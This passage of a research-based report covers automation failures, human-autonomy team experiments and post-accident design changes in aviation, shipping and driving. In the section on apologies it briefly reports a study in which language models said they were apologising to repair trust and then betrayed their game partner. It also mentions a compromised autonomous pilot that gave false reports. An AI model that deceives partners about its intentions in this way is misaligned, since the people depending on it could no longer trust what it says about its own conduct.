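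### EASA's conclusion and the manufacturers' case

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, it was not possible to show sufficiently that extended minimum-crew operations would be as safe as flying with two pilots. It named five concerns:

- detecting that the lone pilot is incapacitated
- fatigue and drowsiness
- sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking
- the loss of cross-checks between pilots
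- physiological needs, such as using the toilet.

The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of the cruise, given suitable procedures and training. They can also point to the "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes that a pilot in Europe may already take while the other flies. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), which was produced for EASA, accepts that waking a resting colleague to help with a problem carries a similar risk during controlled rest and single-pilot cruise.

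However, the proposed rest lasts 120 to 150 minutes, about three times as long, and the returning pilot has more to catch up on. Current guidance allows 20 minutes after a controlled rest for sleep inertia to wear off, but earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes. The captain of Air France 447 came back to an aircraft that was already falling, even though he had left two colleagues in the cockpit.

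Crews in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators tested an arrangement in which one pilot rested while the other flew. When an emergency ended the rest period early, crews said they found it difficult to work as a team again, partly because the resting pilot had just woken and partly because that pilot had been out of the loop for so long. In the experiments on aircraft failures, most participants struggled to follow the rule that the woken pilot must wait before helping. The rule was especially unrealistic when that pilot was the captain, so a safety case that relies on the captain waiting during an emergency has a serious weakness.

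The simulator tests did not show that sleep inertia harmed the crews' performance. A planned return from rest raised no particular concerns, but Rutten and colleagues warn that few pilots took part in the experiment that tested it.

The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems that would help pilots brief each other, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. EASA's conclusion therefore rests on missing proof, which future cockpits might provide. But the burden of proof is on whoever wants to remove a pilot, and the manufacturers cannot expect credit for equipment they have not let independent researchers assess. EASA now plans to have new monitoring and assistance technology proven first on flights with two pilots, which would provide data while keeping the protection of a second pilot.

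### From student experiments to rare failures

The automation in the 2025 conflict experiment failed six times in 90 minutes, while the flaw behind the Qantas 72 accident affected one known flight in millions of hours. Researchers can't keep pilots in a simulator long enough to reproduce such a low rate, so they make failures common and hope that people behave roughly as they would if failures were rare.

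In a related air traffic control experiment with 192 participants, the automation failed only once. People whose highlighting system failed missed the conflict more often than people whose automatic resolution system failed, by 42 percentage points. This is the reverse of the lumberjack effect. Apparently the participants relied on the highlighting to know where to look. People who have seen several failures may learn to search the rest of the screen, which could explain why people with the lower degree of automation did better in the experiment with six failures.

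Real failures are rarer and less expected than laboratory ones, which should make responses slower, but professionals are better trained than students and have far more to lose, which should help them. Only three of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used experts. Those three showed no clearly different pattern, but they are too few to settle whether experts respond differently. The 12.1-second delay in the laboratory is therefore no guide to how long a working controller would take.

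The experiments are more useful for testing explanations than for predicting response times. They show that people can miss a failure they can see, and that a prompt can make them worse at finding problems it doesn't mention. To measure these effects in airline and ship crews, researchers could add one unannounced automation failure to some of the simulator sessions that professionals already attend, and collect the results over several years.

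## Experiments on teams whose autonomous teammate fails

A lone operator whose automation fails can usually try to do the job by hand, although a high degree of automation makes them slower to respond. In a team, the failed member may have controls or information that nobody else has. The humans then have to work around the failure by exchanging messages, sometimes with the failing teammate itself. Researchers at Arizona State University have studied this problem with a simulated drone and a "synthetic" pilot.

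### A drone crew with a synthetic pilot

Three crew members fly the drone and photograph targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot the speed and altitude limits at each target. The pilot flies the drone and agrees with the photographer on an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera. The photographer takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good. They communicate only by text chat, and each has only part of the information, so a good photograph depends on the right messages arriving in time.

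*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises three experiments with this task. In the first, the pilot was always an ordinary participant, but the researchers told the navigator and photographer in half of the 20 teams that the pilot was a computer. Those teams planned less and photographed targets less efficiently, though they liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload. Believing that a teammate is a machine can therefore change how people work with that teammate.

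The next experiment used real software, built on a computer model of human thought called ACT-R. Ambiguous messages could confuse the software and sometimes made it malfunction. Ten teams worked with this software, ten with an untrained human pilot, and ten with an experimenter who followed a script for asking the right questions at the right time. The teams with the experimenter did best. The teams with the software matched those with untrained pilots on overall performance but handled each target less efficiently.

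For the experiment on failures, an experimenter in another room played the pilot and imitated the software's limited vocabulary. This Wizard of Oz method let the researchers give every team the same failures at planned points. Teams flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. From the second mission onwards, each mission included a display failure, which removed information from somebody's screen, and a failure of the pilot. Each failure had a time limit.

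| Failure | What happens | What overcomes it |
|---|---|---|
| Display, type 1 | The photographer's screen stops showing the drone's status. | The photographer gets the information from the pilot. |
| Display, type 2 | The pilot loses altitude and airspeed. | The photographer, whose screen still shows them, passes them on. |
| Display, type 3 | The pilot also loses the time, distance and bearing to the target. | The photographer and the navigator each supply part of what is missing. |
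| Teammate, type 1 | The pilot keeps asking a question that somebody has already answered. | That person gives the pilot information about the next target. |
| Teammate, type 2 | The pilot flies on before the photographer has had time to take the picture. | Somebody notices and sends the pilot back. |
| Teammate, type 3 | The pilot misunderstands and, for example, keeps adjusting altitude for the wrong target. | The navigator gives information for the next target, or the photographer repeats the correct altitude. |

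As the missions went on, teams overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the autonomous pilot's failures. They also did poorly when the pilot was compromised and gave false reports. Pilot failures can be harder to notice than a blank display because a pilot that has misunderstood keeps flying and sending messages, so its teammates have to compare what it is doing with what it should be doing. The downward trend does not prove that teams got worse at handling pilot failures, because the type of failure changed from mission to mission.

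### Volunteering and requesting information

The researchers also analysed the chat messages of 22 teams (Demir and colleagues report 20 for what appears to be the same experiment). They distinguished volunteering information, such as a status update or a suggestion, from requesting it. They sorted the teams into high, medium and low performers, using mission scores, efficiency at targets and the number of failures overcome.

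| Messages per minute | Normal work | Display failure | Teammate failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered, high-performing teams | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Volunteered, low-performing teams | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Requested, high-performing teams | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Requested, low-performing teams | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

Both high-performing and low-performing teams communicated more when something went wrong. The high-performing teams communicated even more when the problem was the pilot, while the low-performing teams' rate did not differ significantly between the two kinds of failure. The high-performing teams also requested more information and volunteered more. The researchers had expected good teams to volunteer information in place of requests, since that would take fewer messages.

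Part of the rise in requests was built into the experiment, because the counts included the pilot's own messages and the pilot repeatedly asked the same question in one of the scripted failures.

The rates are also hard to interpret because the researchers divided the number of messages by the time a team spent on the problem. If two teams each volunteer six messages during a failure, but one solves it in three minutes and the other in six, the faster team's rate is twice as high. The total number of chat messages did not differ significantly between high- and low-performing teams. The researchers concluded that the kind of message mattered rather than the amount, but the better teams may just have needed less time.

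Counting messages also doesn't show what the recipient does with them. In *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of 51 publications, Josten (2026) does not accept frequency alone as evidence that a team is thinking together, and also looks for signs that somebody took up the information and that it changed the team's understanding or coordination. The Royal Majesty's lookouts, for example, volunteered the information the second officer needed, but he did nothing with it.

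Volunteering increased with practice. It dropped in the fifth mission, the first after the break between sessions, and then rose again. A crew that rarely works with its digital teammate may also need time to warm up, which is a problem if the teammate fails early in a voyage.

### Why moderately flexible coordination did best

Demir and colleagues also measured how predictable each team's pattern of messages was. They recorded, minute by minute, which of the three members had sent a message. They then compared the minutes with one another and looked for matches, in which all three members repeated what they had done before. Some matches are isolated, while others belong to a longer sequence that the team repeated. The measure, called determinism, is:

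determinism = matches that belong to repeated sequences ÷ all matches

If a team had 1,000 matches and 470 belonged to repeated sequences, its determinism would be 47%. Scores range from 0% for a team that never repeats itself to 100% for one that repeats itself perfectly.

In the experiment with real software, the example teams scored 52% with the software, 47% with the experimenter and 34% with an untrained human. Demir and colleagues describe these three kinds of team as rigid, moderately stable and unstable, respectively, and the moderately stable ones performed best. A sensible explanation is that a team with no routine has to work out at every target who should tell whom what, while a team that can only follow its routine is stuck when the person who normally supplies the altitude has a blank screen.

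But the moderately stable teams were also the ones with an expert pilot who prompted the others at the right moments. The expert's help could have produced both their good results and their moderate stability score. Some of the software teams' apparent rigidity was silence, since minutes in which nobody writes anything also count as matching.

There is less evidence from the failure experiment. Demir and colleagues show two teams from the final mission, a successful one that scored 48% and an unsuccessful one that scored 54%. They call the successful team the more rigid of the two, which contradicts their own measure. What the teams did is more informative than their scores. Members of the successful team wrote more during every failure and overcame them all. The other team dealt with the display failure, but its navigator took no part when the pilot failed.

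### Two kinds of training

A training experiment provides better evidence that communication matters, because the researchers deliberately changed it. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) gave 30 teams one of three kinds of training before five missions with a scripted pilot.

Ten teams had coordination training. During a single practice mission, their pilot sent or asked for important information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60. The researchers didn't tell participants to copy this but hoped they would pick up the habit, much as airlines hope that crew resource management will teach human crews to speak up. The researchers told another ten teams that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, and that they would have to be persistent. During practice, the pilot was slow to reply,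 and a researcher prompted these teams to send the message again. The remaining ten teams had only the basic training.

In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, coordination training made teams more likely than the basic group to overcome teammate failures, but it did not help with display failures. The researchers had predicted that it would help with display failures and that training about limits would help with teammate failures, but neither prediction was right. They suggest that information had to take an unusual route when a display failed, and teams had practised only the usual one. The analysis covered only three teammate failures for each group of ten teams, or 30 attempts per group, so the result needs repeating.

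Training about the pilot's limits kept trust steady. When asked whether they "trusted the pilot", teams with this training agreed about as much after the last mission as after the first, and by then they agreed more than the other groups did. A longer questionnaire showed no significant effect. More importantly, these teams were no better than the basic group at overcoming the pilot's failures.

One likely reason is that the humans had no decision that their trust could affect. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so the humans could either keep trying to communicate with the pilot or give up. An officer who can switch off an autopilot has a choice, and knowing when the autopilot is likely to fail could improve that choice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against teaching crews what their equipment cannot do, but it does suggest that a warning needs to come with practice in the right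 response.

### Trust and cooperation after a failure

A failure can affect how people treat a teammate long after the problem is over. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people play two rounds of a computer game in which they moved boxes with a robot. Heavy boxes needed both players. For half of the participants, the robot broke eight boxes in the second round and put others in the wrong place.

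Among participants whose robot failed, average trust in it fell from 4.15 to 1.44 on a five-point scale. Their average time to respond when it called for help rose from 15 seconds in the first round to 30, while the average for participants whose robot kept working fell from 12 seconds to 7. The slower group's times varied enormously, so a few people may account for much of its average. The failures had no significant effect on how often people asked the robot for help or carried boxes with it.

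Ignoring a robot that keeps breaking boxes may be good judgement, and Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that some choices could reflect efficiency rather than unwillingness to cooperate. The delay is still a concern for systems that call a human when they reach their limits, as the proposed digital lookout would. If earlier false alarms lead officers to respond slowly, the officers most familiar with the system's faults will be the slowest to help.

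When an autonomous teammate fails, the humans may come to trust each other more. *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, by Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, used the drone task and found that under degraded conditions, trust and volunteered information increased between the two humans but decreased between the humans and the autonomous pilot. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so overcoming its failures required people to keep sending it information, even though it was natural for them to turn to each other instead.

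### Who gets the blame

People judge a machine teammate by more than its performance. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, Gall and Stanton (2024) asked 31 people to guide aircraft past a danger zone with advice from six artificial teammates. All six made errors at the same rate, but each had either a human or a machine face and a rank of one, two or three stars.

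On difficult missions, participants blamed the one-star teammate 0.73 points less on a seven-point scale if it looked human. They blamed the human-looking teammate more when it had three stars than when it had one. The findings about rank are doubtful, because participants did not see a teammate with more stars as more of a leader. Gall and Stanton also conclude that people accepted more of the blame themselves in some conditions, but their two questions asked only how much the teammate was to blame.

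The result for appearance matters to investigators, who often rely on what operators remember about their equipment. If a face can change how much blame people assign for the same error rate, an operator's opinion about who was at fault is weak evidence about the software. The result is also a reason not to give a system a human appearance merely to win trust. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of human-AI teams, reports that people look for signs such as human-like communication when deciding whether to trust an AI teammate, but that a system can have these and still be unreliable.

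After a failure, onlookers may lose trust in the human. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), people who judged an expert working with AI trusted the expert less after a failure, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. This resembles Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which the operator takes the blame. But the researchers did not directly test whether the expert lost more trust than the AI, so the comparison is only suggestive.

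### Whether an apology helps

Admitting a mistake seems to restore some trust. *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants built LEGO cars with instructions from an assistant based on a large language model. Participants trusted the assistant more when it acknowledged its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust, and acknowledging them early tended to work better.

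The choice of explanation matters less. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors* compared an AI doctor that blamed itself for a failure with one that blamed outside causes. The average trust-repair score was 3.99 for self-blame and 3.77 for blaming outside causes, and the difference explained less than 1% of the variation between people. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* cites similar research on robots, in which accepting responsibility for a failure of competence restored more trust than blaming circumstances.

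Designers of safety-critical systems should be careful with this finding. If salt has covered a lookout camera, the officer needs to know that, even if the system would win more sympathy by saying "I made a mistake". An apology can also do harm by restoring trust in a system that still has the fault.

Even a language model's stated intention may be misleading. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examined models playing games in which they could cooperate with a partner or betray it. A model could give "repair trust" as its reason for apologising and then choose betrayal. These games are very different from work on a ship's bridge, but the result suggests that, as a precaution, operators should judge a teammate that has failed by what it does next.

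### Teammates built on language models

The scripted pilot imitated software that struggled to understand plain English. Modern language models understand far more, so teams are likely to face different failures. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reversed the Arizona arrangement by scripting the partner and testing the model. Many of the models' failures came after they had named the problem. The old pilot's repeated questions showed that it had not understood, but a human teammate who reads a model's correct description of the problem could easily assume that the model is dealing with it.

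Repeating a correction is also a less dependable remedy when the teammate is a language model. It worked in the drone experiments because the script made the pilot respond correctly once someone repeated the right information. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude* (2026) tested how language models react when a user corrects them about mathematical questions. Some were almost completely resistant, while others were easily manipulated. A crew could repeat the correct altitude to a resistant model without changing its answer. An easily swayed model would accept the correction, but it would also accept a wrong altitude from a confused officer.

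In *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence*, Chen and Zhang (2025) studied 126 people who planned and wrote a popular astronomy column with either a human partner or an AI partner based on the DeepSeek model. When the AI left out information, trust, communication and performance all suffered. The damage from ambiguous messages depended more on how much trust the team already had. The study is useful evidence that a silent omission can harm a team, but it provides little evidence about how a freely operating model fails, because the researchers scripted much of the AI's output.

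*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who made and who caught the errors in a real team of one human and several AI agents that ran three scientific experiments. The lead agent introduced 45 to 61% of the errors and caught 41 to 48%, including many of its own. The human caught only 12% of the errors made by the agents working under the lead agent in the first two experiments, and 26% in the third.

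The agents also corrected the human, who once gave them the wrong data folder and another time believed that no data had been collected. In the second case, the lead agent checked the files and found some data. The agent had corrected a perceived failure, whereas the crew of the Manawanui had no teammate that could tell them the autopilot was on.

These results show that people and autonomous teammates can check each other, and that a teammate can converse well and still act badly. They do not yet show how people cope when such a teammate's failure leaves them only minutes to respond, because a scientist can usually stop and examine a file. The count would also miss any error that nobody noticed.

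### From a chat window to a working crew

The scripts let the Arizona researchers control the failures but limited the pilot, which did not learn from its teammates or fail in unscripted ways. The participants were mostly students and other young adults, and some teams could not photograph every target in time even when nothing had failed. Fatigue may also have affected the results, since each session lasted seven hours.

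Professionals might recognise failures sooner, or they might be more set in routines that a new teammate disrupts. Some research is starting to involve them. *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Stanford Report, 2026) describes work with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on software that helps pilots diagnose problems in an emergency. Tests with the same pilots could show how experts respond when the software gives the wrong diagnosis.

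Another important difference is that the teams in these experiments use text chat, while crews on a bridge or in a cockpit mostly talk, often while their hands and eyes are busy. Chat leaves a record that a busy person can reread, and it lets researchers count every message. Crews who talk can hear hesitation, but they can also miss or forget a sentence, and an alarm can drown it out. A high rate of volunteered messages that helps in chat might distract a crew when spoken aloud.

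Above all, the drone crews could never take the controls from the pilot, so they did not have to decide when to stop correcting it and fly the drone themselves. Real crews often have to make that decision. On the Manawanui, continued attempts at correction used up the time the officer needed to change mode.

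## Design changes made after accidents and whether they worked

After an accident, makers and regulators can restrict what the machine does, correct how it handles data, redesign the controls, monitor the operator more closely or rewrite the rules. Each change blocks one failure and leaves others possible. Proof that a change worked is scarce. The fullest record is for the collision-avoidance system in airliners, because researchers have used radar to measure how pilots respond to it.

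### Limiting what MCAS can do

In its review of the 737 MAX, the FAA (2020) listed three faults in MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in both crashes. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, could reset and repeat its commands, and had too much authority over the trim. Boeing's *737 Updates* and Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* describe the changes.

| Old behaviour | New behaviour | Failure it blocks |
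|---|---|---|
| A high reading from one sensor could set off MCAS. | The computers compare both sensors and switch MCAS off if they disagree. | One faulty sensor pushes the nose down. |
| MCAS could start again seconds after the pilot trimmed against it. | MCAS acts once per event. | Repeated activations add up to a dive. |
| Repeated activations could trim the nose down further than the pilot could counter with the control column. | The pilot can always counter MCAS with the column alone. | A crew that has not yet understood the fault loses control. |

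The limit on trim is the most valuable of the three because it protects the crew even if both sensors are wrong in the same way. Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is wrong but not which one. Switching MCAS off when they disagree is acceptable only because the aircraft can fly without it, as Leeham News points out.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, one bad sensor can still shake the captain's control column with a false stall warning, as it did on Ethiopian 302. The FAA's directive requires an alert when the two sensors disagree, according to the agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. This alert gives the crew a reason to doubt the stall warning. When the European regulator cleared the aircraft to fly again in January 2021, it also explicitly allowed crews to silence a false stall warning.

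The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that an independent board of specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing examined the redesign for the agency. The board's review is good evidence that the new software prevents the old failure. Later accident figures could add little evidence about the software alone, because pilots also received new procedures and simulator training before the aircraft returned to service.

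### Correcting how Airbus computers handle data

After the Qantas Flight 72 accident, Airbus told A330 crews to switch off any data unit that showed the same symptoms. It later rewrote the calculation that had allowed repeated false spikes in the data to affect the flight controls.

The crew of another Qantas A330 used the temporary procedure in December 2008, after the same kind of unit failure. They switched the unit off, and the aircraft did not pitch down. The flight would probably have ended safely without the procedure, because the dangerous pattern of spikes was very rare. An aircraft that had the same failure in 2006, before the procedure existed, did not pitch down either. The rewritten calculation is a more dependable defence because it does not rely on the crew acting in time, but it leaves the original fault in place, since nobody established why the unit produced false data.

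After JetBlue Flight 1230, an emergency order in November 2025 made operators of Airbus A320-family aircraft return the software in the elevator and aileron computers from version L104 to the previous one, L103+. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced that order in July, still bans L104 but allows later approved computers as well as L103+.

In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, one contributor asked how a software change could help if radiation was flipping bits in the hardware. Another replied that a condition in new code could be more vulnerable to a flipped bit than the code it replaced. Older software can therefore be safer even though it doesn't prevent radiation from flipping bits.

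According to EASA, a software update had introduced the weakness. A FlightGlobal headline cited on the mailing list describes the update as protection against loss of control in flight. If so, going back to L103+ to remove the weakness also removed whatever protection L104 had added. The change took two to three hours per aircraft, according to The Nation's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*.

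### Giving destroyers their levers back

In August 2019 the US Navy announced that it would replace the touch-screen throttles on destroyers like the John S. McCain with physical ones. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the shipbuilding programme, said crews had asked for this more than anything else. Levers let a sailor see and feel when one engine is set lower than the other, as happened on the McCain, where the uneven settings sharpened the ship's turn.

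The new throttle levers do not show which console controls the rudder. The NTSB addressed the McCain's use of backup steering mode separately, by asking the Navy to keep such ships in computer-assisted steering except in an emergency. A crew that had the new throttles but still used backup mode routinely could lose track of which console was steering the ship.

In 2019, the Navy announced that it planned the first installation for the summer of 2020. The announcement was made before any installation, so it is not evidence of how many destroyers have since changed over or whether their crews make fewer mistakes.

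### Watching the driver

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The recall was a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering, and suspended use of the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update should prevent some long lapses in attention, but it doesn't stop a driver from satisfying the checks while thinking about something else.

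In April 2024, months after the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate, citing crashes in updated cars and the agency's own early tests. NHTSA also noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse it. Making a safeguard against inattentive driving optional for the driver weakens it.

NHTSA soon counted 20 crashes in cars that had received the Autopilot update, so the update did not end such crashes. Finding out whether it made them rarer would require knowing how far cars drove with Autopilot on before and after the update, in similar conditions.

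Ford still has more changes to make. In 2026, the NTSB made recommendations to the company after crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, but the agency can't enforce them. To prevent another crash like the one in San Antonio, the driver-monitoring system would have to add up the time a driver spends looking away from the road. Even then, it could miss a driver looking at a phone held in front of the road, as in Philadelphia. Better monitoring also wouldn't make the car brake for a stopped vehicle.

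### Updating a driverless fleet

A company that runs its own driverless cars can change all of them within days because it doesn't have to persuade owners. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, a month after one dragged a pedestrian. The new software made cars stay still after such a collision instead of pulling over. This prevents dragging if the car detects the collision, but a stopped car can block traffic.

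Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise never tested the new software over that many miles, because General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars whose software could let them pass a school bus while its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. Waymo had finished installing the new software in November. By then, Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. It reported that five of them happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about software changes.

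The illegal pass in Austin on 12 January 2026 also came after the update, but it is not evidence against the new software. The software had stopped the car, which drove on because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Waymo's report of no citations since March 2026 is encouraging, but a count of every encounter with a stopped bus would be stronger evidence, because a car can pass one illegally without anyone issuing a citation.

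### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which communicates with the equipment on nearby aircraft. It first warns the pilots of traffic. If a collision still looks possible, it issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken order such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

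On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. They were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, and Zurich air traffic control was handling both. This account follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators.

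One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace while his colleague rested, an arrangement managers had tolerated at night for years. He was using two workstations and two radio frequencies, and was busy with a late Airbus approaching another airport. Technicians' work on the radar system had disabled the visual conflict alert, and nobody had made that clear to him. The alert would have given him about two and a half minutes' warning. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get through, because the main telephone was off and the backup was faulty.

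| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic. | TCAS warns of traffic. | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain soon begins one. | The crew begins to descend as TCAS orders a climb. | |
| 21:34:59 | | The co-pilot points out the order to climb. The captain answers that the controller is guiding them down. | |
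| 21:35:03 | | The crew acknowledges the controller. | Repeats the order, then gives the other aircraft's position on the wrong side. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders a faster descent. | | |
| 21:35:19 | The crew reports a "TCAS descent". | | Does not take in the message. |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS orders a faster climb. The co-pilot points this out too. | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. | | |

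All 71 people died. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, the controller thought he had solved the problem and went back to the Airbus.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Either order could have worked by itself. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev, following the controller's order to descend, would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed as the other descended.

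The Tupolev's crew had some reason for their choice. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The co-pilot who questioned the descent twice had no official role on the flight, and the others did not support him.

### A clearer rule and a late software change

The danger was already known from January 2001, when a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS over Japan and two wide-bodied airliners narrowly missed each other. ICAO (2002) reminded governments that training guidance from 1997 called for pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict, but training guidance does not determine what an airline's manual says.

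ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes the change that followed. A letter in August 2002 asked governments to act urgently, and ICAO amended its procedures the next year. The wording in ICAO (2003) requires pilots to respond to an advisory at once, follow it even against a controller's instruction, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots may depart from the advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and a stall or ground-proximity warning takes precedence.

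The amended rule removes the doubt about whether pilots should obey TCAS or the controller, but controllers still depend on a busy pilot's radio call to learn that TCAS has issued an order. Over Überlingen, that call came 23 seconds after the order. The BFU recommended sending the information to controllers automatically.

TCAS version 7.0 also had a software flaw. It could reverse its orders if one crew went the wrong way, telling the climbing aircraft to descend and the other to climb, but not while two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other, according to *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Over Überlingen both aircraft were descending together, and TCAS did not reverse its orders.

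Chabert (2004) reports in *SIR Final Report* that engineers had identified this flaw early in 2000 and drafted a correction the same year, which his project then improved. The revised software checks whether its own aircraft is moving against the order, and whether the two aircraft are still heading for the same height. The second check matters because normally only one of the two systems may start a reversal.

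Chabert's team compared the old and new software in simulated encounters. Each figure below is a risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it, so lower is better.

| Simulated encounters | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| International model, both crews obey | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| International model, one crew does not | 11.0% | 7.0% |
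| European model, both crews obey | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| European model, one crew does not | 19.0% | 16.8% |

As its designers intended, the software correction helped most when one crew did not follow the system's instructions. But it helped far less than having both crews follow them. In the European model, the remaining risk with the new software was about seven times as high when one crew did not follow the instructions as when both did.

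The new software became part of version 7.1. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) tested that version on more than eight million simulated encounters based on US radar tracks, partly to check that the new reversals caused no harm when both crews obeyed. Version 7.1 also replaced the order "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots had unintentionally responded to in the wrong direction, with "level off, level off". EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) gives the European deadlines as March 2012 for new aircraft and December 2015 for existing ones. The later deadline came more than 15 years after engineers found the flaw and 13 years after the collision.

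### What pilots did afterwards

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. It examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, but could not assess 144 of them because the data lacked the required speed.

They judged the responses in two ways. The strict method compared each aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed TCAS required. The lenient method allowed five seconds for the pilot to react and then a reasonable time for the aircraft to change course. The last two columns below combine their separate counts for climb and descend orders.

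| Response after 8 seconds | All orders, strict | All orders, lenient | Climb or descend, strict | Climb or descend, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% | 24% | 31% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 40% | 61% | 62% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% | 12% | 3% |
| Too strong | 5% | 4% | 3% | 3% |

The 34% figure for opposite responses is probably far too high. The strict method counts a response as opposite if a fast-climbing aircraft is still climbing eight seconds after TCAS orders it to level off, even if the pilot is reducing the climb. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the controllers' and pilots' federations for better recurrent training, repeats the figure from the study's first edition, which predates the lenient method. The strict and lenient totals are not fully comparable, because the lenient one covers fewer level-off orders.

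By either method, fewer than a third of pilots' responses to climb and descend orders were correct. Many of the weak responses may have been harmless, and the study did not examine the pilots' reasons. But in close encounters with a climb or descend order, aircraft whose pilots complied passed further apart on average, although only a handful of cases support this.

Over 14 days, 0.6% of airline flights spent at least five minutes in a mode that warns of traffic but gives crews no orders to follow. Michalski and Drozdowski think most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. The mistake is easy to overlook because the display still shows nearby aircraft.

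The study can't show whether the rule change failed, because it has no comparable measurement from before 2003, when compliance might have been even worse. It does show that pilots did not reliably follow a clear rule that was nearly two decades old. SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) still listed unfollowed advisories among Europe's top five operational hazards.

There is even less evidence on the software correction. Only five of the second advisories in the study were reversals. Two crews followed them correctly, one responded too strongly, one responded too weakly and one went the wrong way. The case for the correction is based on simulation, including replays of four real encounters, one of which was Überlingen.

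### Why a quiet record proves little

Suppose a failure happens on average once in 28 million flight hours, roughly the known record of the Qantas 72 flaw. The airline industry makes a change and then flies another 28 million hours without a repeat. If the change did nothing at all, the chance of such a quiet period would still be about 37%. For failures that occur independently at a steady rate, the formula is:

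chance of no repeat = e^(−expected number of failures)

If a fix has failed, the chance of seeing no repeats drops below 5% only after enough time for about three to be expected, which is 84 million hours in this case. By the same reasoning, Cruise would have needed 30 million to 300 million miles without a repeat to show that its update had worked. But one repeat of exactly the same failure can show within a day that a correction is incomplete.

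After an accident, crews also become more careful for a while, companies report more, and regulators may require training along with new equipment. An industry also tends to act after an unusually bad run of accidents, when the next period would probably have been better anyway.

To help judge whether a design change worked, researchers can count events that are more common than the accident. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) found one TCAS advisory for every 6,567 flight hours, often enough to measure how pilots respond without waiting for a collision. For Waymo, the equivalent would be encounters with stopped school buses, and for the Navy, it would be transfers of steering between consoles. Engineers can also feed the original fault into the new system, as Chabert's team did. This can show that the old failure no longer happens, but it may miss a new one, such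 as the weakness that came with the A320 update.

### When retraining is enough

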